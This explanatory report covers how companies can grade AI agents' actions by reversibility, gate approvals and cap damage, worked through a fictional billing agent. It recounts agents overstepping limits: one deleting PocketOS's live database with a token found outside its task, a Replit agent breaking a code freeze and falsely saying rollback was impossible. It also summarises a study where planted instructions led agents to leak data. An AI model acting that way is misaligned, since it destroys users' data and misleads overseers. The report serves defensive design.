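# Managing AI agents that act: which actions need approval, and who answers for the harm

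## What changes when an AI feature acts instead of advising

An AI agent uses software tools to take actions towards a goal, while an ordinary chatbot only produces text. An agent can send an email, edit a file, book a flight or pay a bill. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. A company that puts an agent into a product has to decide which actions need approval and who answers for the harm when one goes wrong.

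A language model by itself only turns text into more text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to tools, which are functions in other software, and describes each tool to the model. The model can then make a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, such as "issue refund" with an account number and an amount. The surrounding program runs the request and returns the result to the model. The model uses that result to produce its next output, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or a person has to step in.

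*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools, and the environment (the files and systems the agent can reach). In the guide's example, an agent files receipts from a business trip. Its harness might flag any expense over $100, and without tools the model could read a receipt but not submit it. A company can set limits at any of the four parts, and a product team that buys its model from another company still controls most of the other three.

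Many tool calls only read data. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts agent tools into perception tools, which fetch data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something. A consequential action is a tool call that changes something outside the conversation: money, data, access rights, or what the company has told other people. Four UK regulators draw a similar line in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). They class a system as an assistant if it only searches for live information, and as an agent if it uses that information to plan and carry out a task of several steps.

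### One billing complaint, two products

A fictional company sells scheduling software by monthly subscription. All its figures in this report are made up for illustration. A customer writes that the company charged her $60 twice in March and asks for one payment back.

In the drafting version of the product, the AI feature looks up a customer's account, finds two charges of $60, and drafts a refund and an apology for a support employee to review. The employee opens the account and sees that the charges belong to two separate workspaces, one of which the customer's colleague opened in February, so the company owes her nothing. The employee throws the draft away and writes an explanation instead, losing two minutes to the model's mistake.

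In the acting version, the same model makes the same misreading, but the program issues the refund and sends the apology within seconds. The $60 is gone, and the customer has a written statement that the company double-charged her. To correct the error, the company has to charge her card again or write off the money, and either way it has to take back what it told her. If it does nothing, she will reasonably expect another refund in April.

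The employee who pressed the refund button also looked at the account first. Automating the button removed that check, which was probably never on anyone's process chart. Staufer and colleagues observe that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly.

Say 500 such complaints arrive each week and the model misreads 4% of them, or 20. If employees catch 16 of those, the drafting version pays out four wrong refunds, or $240 a week. The acting version pays all 20, or $1,200. But reviewing 500 drafts at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours a week, and saving those hours is the main reason to build the acting version. Employees may also catch fewer than 16, since people who approve things all day don't always read them.

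The two versions also differ in how quickly someone notices a repeated mistake, which the weekly totals don't show. The model is likely to repeat its mistakes, because any customer with two workspaces can trigger the same one. An employee who sees it three times in a morning will probably tell someone, but the acting version keeps issuing refunds until a customer complains or someone notices an odd monthly total. Legal responsibility was also easy to ignore while an employee issued each refund, but it becomes an urgent question with the first serious loss.

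The version that acts is a billing-support agent, which is the example from here on. It can make six kinds of tool call: look up an account, draft a reply, send a reply, issue a refund, cancel a subscription and delete an account. Looking up an account and drafting a reply change nothing outside the conversation. The other four are consequential because a sent reply reaches the customer, a refund moves money, a cancellation ends her service and a deletion destroys her data.

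Reading data can still do damage. If the agent looks up the wrong account and copies the details into a reply, it has leaked someone's personal data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of real tool calls, lists retrieving and displaying patients' medical records among the riskier groups of tool use, though doing so changes no records.

### Autonomy is partly a design choice

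The two versions of the billing product share a model but differ in how much the company lets the software do before a person gets involved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers should treat an agent's level of autonomy as a deliberate decision, separate from how capable the model is. An agent with excellent benchmark scores has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while even an agent that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching.

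To show that the two can vary independently, their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the same model, with the same tools, would handle one request at five levels of autonomy. The request is for a study of generative AI's economic impact in the United States. Each level is named after the role left to the user. The same comparison works for the billing complaint.

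| Level | User's role | Division of work | The billing complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request | The employee investigates and calls up a summary of the charges |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The agent compares the charges while the employee writes the reply |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's expertise and preferences | The agent works the case and asks whether a refund or a credit is better |
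| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only at a blocker or for a required sign-off | The agent settles the case but waits for a yes before paying |
| 5 | Observer | The user can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent pays and replies, and the employee may read about it later |

The scheme doesn't quite fit a customer-facing agent. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, but no company wants customers to approve their own refunds, so a support employee has to fill the role. Grading automation this way is an old practice. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, through a later model by Parasuraman and colleagues, to the levels of driving automation.

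The designer's choice may only partly determine how autonomously an AI feature acts. In its study of tool calls, Anthropic describes autonomy as depending jointly on the model, the user and the product. Part of the evidence comes from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, whose longest uninterrupted stretches of work (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, but if it had come from the models' ability alone, it should have jumped at each release. This evidence is indirect, because the users, their tasks and the product were all changing during those months. The longest stretches also shortened somewhat after mid-January.

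By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off, and many do as they gain experience. The model also stops to ask for clarification more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. So the product's design limits what the agent may do unattended, and the model and the user determine how much it does within that limit. For the billing team, the limit is the part to get right, because a program that blocks account deletions is a stronger protection than a model that usually pauses before them.

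### Why one level for the whole product is too coarse

Suppose the team picks a single level for its agent. If the employee must approve every consequential action, all 500 replies wait in a queue each week and most of the 17 hours of work return. If the employee only observes, the agent can delete accounts without approval. A level in between gives the agent too much freedom to delete accounts and too little to answer a routine question about an invoice date.

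The "approver" level requires someone to list in advance which actions need approval, as the user does in Feng and colleagues' example. Their essay leaves open how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential, which is a good reason for the company to write the list itself instead of leaving it to the model's judgment during the task.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formalizes this separation, with one setting for whether an agent may take part in an action and another for how independently the action may proceed. Its scale runs from only observing, to recommending, to acting after human approval, to acting alone within set bounds, to delegating bounded authority to other agents. Under this scheme, the billing agent could recommend a deletion, issue a refund after approval and send a routine reply alone while handling the same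 complaint. Some consumer products already work like this. Anthropic's Claude apps let users mark each action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked, so a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. The program enforces such a setting at an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person, a rule or another model allows it.

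Product managers often think of autonomy as a series of stages. Tiwari's *Product management for Agentic AI* has agents start by making suggestions, then take partial steps with approval, and finally act independently within guardrails. This is a sensible rollout plan, and she recommends beginning with low-risk tasks. It works better when each action goes through the stages separately, because good results with replies are little evidence that the agent can safely cancel subscriptions. She also describes an agent assigned to optimise meeting schedules that began cancelling recurring one-to-one meetings and Friday social hours to free up time for focused work. Evidently, either permission to move meetings included permission to cancel them, or nobody had thought to withhold permission to cancel.

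Deciding action by action depends on tools that each do one thing. "Issue refund" has a clear meaning and a clear worst case. A tool that clicks a mouse or controls a web browser could issue a refund, delete an account or download a virus, and permission to click covers all of them. Stein notes that narrow tools are easier to govern for this reason, but finds that general-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The billing team would be better off giving its agent six narrow tools and no browser.

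### How companies were using agents in 2026

In a February 2026 study of how agents use their tools, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude, and had Claude label each call. In 80% of the calls, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73%, a human appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Customer service, sales, finance and other fields each accounted for no more than a few percent.

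These numbers offer limited reassurance to a team building a billing agent. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the billing agent does nearly the same thing in every case it handles. A complaint takes a look-up, a draft, a sent reply and perhaps a refund, so a quarter to a third of the agent's calls would count as irreversible, even without counting refunds. The 0.8% figure comes from a sample full of code edits, and sampling by call increases their share, since a coding task with a hundred file edits counts a hundred times. Even at 0.8%, the sample contains about 8,000 irreversible actions.

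The labels are also imperfect. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, so the study relies on Claude's label for each call, checked against internal data where possible. When staff validated the labels by hand, those marking no human involvement were nearly always right, but some marked a human as involved when none was, for instance because a transcript contained a person's message that the agent was only moderating. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimates may also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff can review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

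The study also examined each call on its own and could not reconstruct the sequence around it. This matters because a harmless look-up followed by a harmless-looking message can add up to a leak. The study also could not separate real use from tests, and several of the riskiest groups of calls looked like security evaluations. Its headline shares are reported separately, so they don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a human involved, which is the figure a product team would most want.

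Later sources measure tool downloads and coding sessions. Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 public agent tools and found that action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of public packages of tools that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a weak sign of use, since developers try many tools that never reach a working product, but the shift toward action tools is clear enough. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, and each instruction led to around ten actions on average. These sessions are again mostly software work, where a user can often test the result before anyone else depends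 on it.

Surveys of companies show more caution, and their results are less steady. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms in a May survey limited agents to looking things up. Only 5% of the retailers let an agent execute anything, and then only with human approval. The survey covered 60 executives at large American firms, so that 5% may well be a single company. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers firms that already deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said their firms let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. In July, the share was 75%. The drop may partly reflect differences in who answered each month, and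 both figures combine firms that had removed human review with firms that only planned to.

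## Listing the agent's actions and testing whether each can be undone

A company that wants its agent to do more than look things up has to know which of the agent's actions it can undo, and it can't determine this from the tools' names.

### Writing the list

The team starts by listing every tool call the agent can make. Next to each call, it writes what changes when the call succeeds, in words a support employee would use, such as "the customer gets $60 back on her card" rather than "creates a refund object". It then notes which details of the call (its arguments) alter the effect and who outside the company learns something from it. Noting that an undo button exists is not enough to describe reversibility, so the entry also records how much of the effect can be undone, who can undo it, how, until when, and how much money or effort that would take.

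Calendar events show why a tool call's arguments matter. The call documented in Google's *Events* for adding an event to a calendar can create a private reminder or invite fifty strangers. The caller can add guests, write a description, and have Google notify every guest, only the guests who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. Google warns that some emails may be sent anyway. Google (2018) also announced that guests who don't use its calendar would always get an email when someone creates, changes or deletes an event.

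Suppose an agent invites a supplier to a meeting and writes in the description that the company would accept a 10% price rise. The supplier now knows this, just as if the agent had sent an email, and deleting the event only sends the supplier another message. So the team should grade "create event" with outside guests the same as "send email", and keep a milder grade for events with no guests.

Some calls also do more than their names suggest. According to Stripe's *Delete a customer*, deleting a customer from the payment company's system also immediately cancels her active subscriptions and removes her card details. A team that listed this call only as "removes the customer's record" would miss that it ends her service and destroys the card details the team would need to bill her again.

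The list must also cover everything the agent's credentials allow, which may go far beyond the tools its developers had in mind. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. A single call removed the database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine, as Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* on the blog of Railway, which hosted the database, and the token gave it access to the whole account.

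A person who deleted the same data in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, where the deletion took effect immediately. The same action therefore needed a different grade for each route. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that PocketOS at first understood the data to be unrecoverable, but Railway later recovered it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

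Tools often come with labels that can help fill in the list. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has four labels, which cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. A program should treat an unlabelled tool as risky on all four counts, though not all programs do. The standard's maintainers call the labels hints because the supplier of a tool writes them and can get them wrong or lie. None of the four covers who could reverse an action, how long they would have, or what it would cost.

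### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes a scale that does cover these things. Its five classes run from R0, for calls that change nothing, to R4, for calls that nobody can undo.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing | Reading an invoice |
| R1 | Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
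| R2 | Compensable | A known further step, at a limited and predictable cost, that leads to a result the company accepts as equivalent | Creating a database table, where removing it can leave a harmless trace |
| R3 | Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or an open-ended effort | Changing who has access to a system |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a customer |

A call takes the class of its worst effect, assuming the tool works as intended. Its arguments can lower the class only if someone has written a rule for that specific safe form. Looking harmless isn't enough, because a database query that begins with a read command can still trigger a function that changes data. A call that the scheme doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes measure only recoverability, so the team has to assess separately how much damage a call could do.

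R1 requires exact restoration, which has three conditions. The first is a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example from agents that modify their own settings. If an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60, the new setting contains only the 60, so the system can restore the 30 only if it saved that value beforehand. Of 600 changes that a model wrote in the paper's experiment, 197 worked but failed a test of whether the system could reverse them.

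Next, the agent's principal must be able to restore the old state without anyone else's help. The principal is the actor whose existing permissions the agent uses. A log of every change meets the first condition but not this one if only a database administrator can restore from it. The PocketOS deletion also failed this condition because the startup recovered its data only with Railway's help, which makes the action R3 at best.

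Finally, an action can be undone only if nobody outside the company has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Emails and calendar invitations fail this condition. The company can delete its own copy of a message, and sometimes the recipient's, but the recipient still knows what it said, even if the company sends a correction. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the message afterwards.

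They treat incidental notifications differently. If a change triggers an automatic email, their scheme grades the change by whether someone can reverse it and ignores the email. They acknowledge that the boundary is unclear, and a calendar invitation is a borderline case. A product team would do better to ask whether an outsider learns something that matters, and to use R4 if so.

### Restoration and compensation

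Restoration puts things back as they were, while compensation makes up for one action with another and usually leaves some of the first action's effects in place. A company that wrongly charges a customer can refund her, but she may have paid an overdraft fee in the meantime, and she'll remember the mistake.

Software engineers have worked on how to undo actions for decades. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its classes of agent actions to the "saga", a 1987 database technique that splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for developers of cloud software, notes that cancelling a flight may not bring a full refund, and that the compensating step can itself fail. It recommends recording how to reverse each step as the job runs, and leaving irreversible steps until every critical check has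 passed. The billing agent should therefore reply to the customer last, since otherwise she may read about a refund that the payment system then rejects.

Resetting an agent neither restores the outside world nor compensates for what the agent did. *Revisable by Design* distinguishes the state of the outside world from what the agent knows, which a developer can always roll back by deleting the later part of its conversation. If the developer rolls back only the agent, it loses its record of what it did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, warns that such an agent may repeat a payment, using a slightly different request that the payment service treats as new. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any rollback mechanism.

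A product that offers "undo" should also show users what it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a prototype whose rollback screen previews the steps the software would reverse and marks the effects it can't compensate for automatically. A billing employee who clicks "undo" on a finished case should see that the software will restore the subscription but the customer has already read the email.

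### How reliable the grades are

Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol. They put 62.1% in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 (57%) are in R4. The grades are drafts that the two researchers wrote with AI assistance. Because the study counted tools rather than uses, its results don't contradict Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agent actions appeared irreversible. Agents may call the irreversible tools much less often.

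The researchers then converted the tools' own labels into the five classes and compared the results with their grades. The two differed for 118 of the 481 tools whose labels they could convert. The labels gave a more severe class for 85 tools and a milder one for 33. All 13 of the R2 tools differed, because the labels can't express compensation. If a company required approval from R2 upwards, the labels and the grades would lead to different decisions on 61 tools. Twenty of these would need approval under the researchers' grades but not under the labels, including ten labelled read-only but graded R4. The comparison doesn't prove which classification is right for any particular tool, but it does show that a team can't copy the labels into its inventory and consider the grading finished.

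A review of the draft grades gave weaker support. Sufi rated 148 tools and matched the draft on 75. He put 67 in a more severe class and six in a milder one. His review wasn't independent, since he is one of the two authors and, for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, where agreement was poor, so weighting by how common each class is in the full list would raise the match from 51% to about 74%.

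The pattern of disagreement is more useful than either percentage. The review confirmed only one of 31 R1 grades, compared with 28 of 34 R0 grades and 30 of 34 R4 grades. People apparently agree that reading a record is harmless and that sending an email is final, but claims that a change can be undone tend to fail when someone asks who would undo it and who has already seen it. A team short of time should check its R1 entries first.

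Waghmare and Sufi also worked out where an approval gate based on their classes would have paused 2,158 recorded agent runs. The runs came from two public benchmarks and used one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, an attacker had planted instructions in material that the agent read. The gate required approval for actions rated R2 or higher. Once the agent had read data, the gate also treated any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. They compared the gate with a simpler rule that requires approval before every action that writes something.

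The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could tie it to a particular action. Their gate would have paused all 29 actions, while the simpler rule would have paused 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating a web page visit as a possible leak, since an agent can hide private data in the web address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their gate also paused only 18. The replay is a good reason to check where "read-only" tools can send data, but it provides little evidence about the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't tie to a particular action. It also involved no real approvals, so it can't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

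The gate's careful grading of actions didn't reduce interruptions. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule. Saving copies of private files first, which moves some edits into R1, would have removed only one of those requests.

### How undo can erase someone else's work

In small experiments from the same study, the researchers carried out actions and then tried to reverse them. In one, a simulated agent edited a text file, and a simulated colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the file. A more cautious rule restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it left the file alone and deferred the undo. A three-way merge, which compares the original file, the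 agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge also deferred the undo.

The saved copy would have passed a test that only compared the file with its original state. The same thing happened with a database. A tool created a table, and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact starting state, but also deleted the row.

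Another experiment used Git, a system in which programmers save their work as a series of "commits". The documented way to undo a commit removes the latest one. If a colleague has added a commit since the agent's, the command removes the colleague's commit from the history instead of the agent's, though the colleague's file survives on disk. The undo also failed when the programmer was halfway through merging two versions of a project, because it restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge. The researchers had graded this tool R1.

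Whether closing a browser tab can be fully undone depends on the browser and how the page handles text. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. If the page saved the text locally after every keystroke, it survived in all three.

All these tests used invented files and a few hand-picked cases, and people's later changes never happened while an undo was running, so the results can't be used to estimate how often undo fails in real companies. But one failure disproves a claim that an action can always be undone, and the risk to later work also exists outside these tools. Microsoft warns cloud developers that restoring an original state can overwrite changes made by other parts of the same system.

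The billing agent could cause the same problem. Suppose it wrongly schedules a cancellation on Monday, and the customer updates her billing address on Tuesday. Restoring the copy of her account from before the cancellation would save her subscription but bring back the old address. The undo should therefore reverse only the agent's change, in this case the cancellation setting, and leave the rest of the record alone.

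### A recovery test

Before a team relies on "undo" for any action, it can run a test on a copy of the system with made-up customers:

1. Record the state of everything the action might touch, including linked records, invoices, backups and outgoing messages.
2. Carry out the action with the agent's own credentials and through the route the agent would use, since a person's dashboard may have an undo that the agent's route lacks.
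3. Have a second person make a legitimate change to the same record, and then another to a linked one.
4. Undo the action with the agent's credentials. If that fails, have an employee do it, and note who it took, how long it took and what it cost.
5. Check that the mistake is gone, that the later changes are still there, and that nothing else has moved. Check what arrived in the test customer's inbox.
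6. Repeat the action, but cut the connection after the system has carried it out and before the agent gets confirmation. Count how many times the effect occurred.
7. Interrupt the undo halfway and run it again. Then try it just before and just after any deadline.

An action is rated R1 only if the agent's own undo passes every check and nobody outside has seen the change. If the undo needs an employee, the action is rated R3, no matter how quickly the employee works. The team should run the test again whenever it changes a tool or a supplier changes its system.

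Cutting the connection matters because a timeout doesn't show whether the refund went through, and trying again may pay the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,880 pairs of runs, each made up of a normal run and one in which the service did what the agent asked but the confirmation was lost. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. In the pairs where they did so, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. With plain retrying, the action happened more than once in 53% of runs.

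The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a code attached to each request so that the service can recognise a repeat. For a subscription renewal, keys raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100%. But they work only if the service checks them. Five of the twelve workflows had no protection against duplicates, and in those five every plain retry repeated the action. The overall 46.7% therefore depends heavily on which services the researchers chose. Their two main models were also very small, although commercial models showed the same gap between normal work and recovery. A billing team should find out whether its payment company honours such keys, then confirm it by sending the same refund request twice.

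### Grading the billing agent

Suppose the fictional scheduling company bills its customers through Stripe. Its agent has six tool calls, but the list of actions needs seven rows, because cancelling a subscription immediately and cancelling it at the end of the billing period are different actions, even though the agent uses the same call for both.

| Tool call | Effect in plain words | Way back | Class |
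|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an account | Nothing changes | None needed | R0 |
| Draft a reply | Nothing changes outside the conversation | None needed | R0 |
| Send a reply | The customer learns what the message contains | None; a correction is a second message | R4 |
| Issue a refund | Money goes back to the customer's card | An employee can cancel it for a very short time; after that, a new charge | R3 |
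| Cancel a subscription at period end | The subscription won't renew | The agent can switch renewal back on until the period ends | R1 until then |
| Cancel a subscription immediately | The customer's service stops | A new subscription | R3 |
| Delete an account | The record and card details go, and any subscription ends | None | R4 |

Card refunds can be hard to undo. An agent using Stripe's API can issue a card refund but can't cancel it. Stripe's *Cancel a refund* limits API cancellation to refunds that are waiting for the customer to do something. According to *Canceling a refund*, someone has to cancel a card refund in the dashboard, which is possible only for a short time. After that, the company has to charge the customer again. Checkout.com, another payment company, doesn't let anyone cancel a refund. In *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, it offers to try reversing one on request,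 and otherwise suggests warning the customer and then making a new charge.

The company could reasonably move small refunds to R2 by deciding in advance to write off any mistake under, say, $100. It would then know the cost and have accepted it. The write-off covers only the money, so the message telling the customer she was double-charged remains R4.

Whether a subscription cancellation can be undone depends mostly on when it takes effect. According to Stripe's *Cancel subscriptions*, a company can reverse a scheduled cancellation at any time until the billing period ends, but an immediate cancellation, which is the default, is final. An immediate cancellation also stops Stripe from automatically collecting the customer's outstanding invoices, according to Stripe's *Cancel a subscription*, so a new subscription doesn't restore everything. The team should build its tool so that the agent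 can only schedule cancellations.

Even then, R1 is the right grade only if the customer hasn't acted on the news. If an automatic email tells her that her subscription is ending and she signs up with a competitor, switching renewal back on won't bring her back. The team can hold that email for a day or grade the action more severely.

These grades depend on Stripe's system as well as on the actions. Maxio, another billing system, can resume a cancelled subscription within the same billing period as though the cancellation had never happened, according to its *Reactivate or Resume a Subscription*. A company that switched suppliers would therefore have to grade the action again. A company can also improve a grade by changing its own tool. For example, a "delete account" tool that deletes accounts at once could be changed to close the account first and erase the data 30 days later. If an employee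 can reopen the account during those 30 days, the action moves from R4 to R3.

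## Limiting how much damage one mistake can do

An action that the agent can fully undo may still do serious harm if the agent repeats it many times. Suppose a fault makes the billing agent schedule 3,000 cancellations in six hours overnight. The agent can reverse each one until that customer's billing period ends. But if billing dates fall evenly across the month, about 100 of those subscriptions will lapse every day until someone acts. Some of the 3,000 customers may have asked to cancel, so an employee has to check every case. At two minutes each, that takes 100 hours.

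The blast radius of a mistake is the most people, records, systems or money it can affect before someone stops it. It depends partly on the value of each action, such as the largest refund the agent can issue, and on how many people or records one action reaches. The same tool may email one customer or the whole mailing list. The agent's access to other systems determines whether a mistake can spread to them.

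The damage also depends on how fast the agent acts and how long it takes someone to notice. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If a person watching had needed ten seconds to notice and stop it, the agent would already have deleted more than 4,000 files.

### Calculating the exposure

For actions that cost money, the team can estimate the worst case by multiplying three numbers:

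**Exposure = actions per hour × maximum value per action × hours until stopped**

Suppose the refund tool can issue up to 200 refunds an hour, each for at most $50. If a fault begins at midnight and nobody notices until the first employee arrives at six, the company could lose 200 × $50 × 6 = $60,000.

| Protection | Calculation | Most the company can lose |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the $50 limit | 200 × $50 × 6 | $60,000 |
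| A cap of $1,000 on all refunds in any 60 minutes | $1,000 × 6 | $6,000 |
| An alarm that stops the agent after 30 minutes, with no cap | 200 × $50 × 0.5 | $5,000 |
| Both | One hour's allowance, gone in six minutes | $1,000 |

The rate of 200 an hour is the fastest the software allows. Even if all 500 weekly complaints arrive during a 40-hour week, the agent would normally handle only 12 or 13 an hour. It would reach 200 only if something went wrong, such as a loop that kept reprocessing old complaints. The $1,000 cap allows 20 refunds an hour at the maximum value, so it would rarely interfere with normal work.

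In this example the cap and the alarm save similar amounts, but the alarm is easier to get wrong. If it only emails an employee who is asleep, the exposure goes back to $60,000. The cap works while everyone is asleep, as long as all copies of the agent share it. Five copies with separate caps could pay out $5,000 an hour. The $50 limit on a single refund also needs a limit on each customer's total refunds, because an agent that can't refund $60 at once might issue two refunds of $30.

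Neither protection catches a slow mistake. Suppose the agent misreads 20 complaints a week, as in the first example, and wrongly pays $50 on each. That is $1,000 a week, which is far too little to reach an hourly cap but adds up to $13,000 over 13 weeks if nobody checks. The capped agent would lose less than that in its worst night, so the team also needs to check a sample of ordinary refunds.

The formula leaves out harm that has no price per action. In the uncapped example, 1,200 customers might also receive an apology for a double charge that never happened. The formula is also of little use when a single action can destroy most of what the company has, as happened at PocketOS.

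### PocketOS, April 2026

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the fullest account of the deletion at PocketOS, the startup from the previous section whose software runs car rental firms' bookings, payments and customer records. Crane, the company's founder, posted it on X on 25 April 2026, the day after the deletion.

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account, the agent was working in staging, a test version of the software that customers don't use, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of data storage at the hosting company Railway. To do so, it looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent Railway one request, which deleted the live database and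 the backups in the same volume within nine seconds.

Abdelwahab's account for Railway supports the central facts and adds that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. The claims about the credential mismatch, the token's original purpose and how PocketOS had set up Cursor rely on Crane's account. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery, and Leib (2026) had asked both companies for comment for *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

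The deletion happened on a Friday. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, which was missing every reservation and customer added since, including some customers Stripe was still billing. He spent the day helping firms rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

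News reports describe a 30-hour outage, but Crane's customers were already working again on the old backup when he wrote his post, a little over 30 hours after the deletion. They still didn't have their recent data, and Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could recover it. He had contacted Railway's chief executive publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. According to Leib, Crane announced on Sunday that the two had been in touch and that Railway had restored the data within 30 minutes of the chief executive stepping in. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before the right person at Railway took up the case.

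The recent backups had never been entirely lost. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion also made them look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. He doesn't say which copy Railway used. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review published in August 2026, wrongly states that nobody could recover the backups.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Many reports called this a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such systems generate text from patterns and may produce an apology to please the user. The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but decent evidence of which rules it was given, since Crane says the rules in the reply match his project's rules and Cursor's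 published ones.

### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, an agent made by Replit, whose tools build software from plain-language requests, had deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. The database held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which barred any changes, and had repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran destructive commands anyway after some of its database queries came back empty. It then told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but the rollback worked when he tried it himself.

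Much of this account also comes from the customer, but Replit confirmed the main point. Fortune (2025) quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledging that an agent in development had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and Lemkin's team didn't realise this. The harm was smaller than at PocketOS. Lemkin says in Heise's *Artificial intelligence* that the data was real but the app was only a demo, though he lost about 100 hours of work.

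The data survived in both cases, but the person who needed it had reason to think it was lost. Crane relied on a dashboard that didn't show his recent backups, and Lemkin relied on an agent that was wrong about its own platform. A company should find out how its backups work by restoring one before an emergency, and it shouldn't rely on the agent that caused the damage for advice on repairing it.

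### What each control would have changed

| Control | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume | An account that could only read live data could not have deleted it |
| Separate test and live systems | PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token worked outside it | Separate databases would have confined the damage to test data |
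| Backups the agent can't reach | A recent copy outside Railway would have let Crane restore the data himself | A working rollback existed, and Lemkin used it |
| Delayed deletion | Crane could have cancelled the deletion, since he noticed within minutes | It would have helped only if the delay covered records inside the database |
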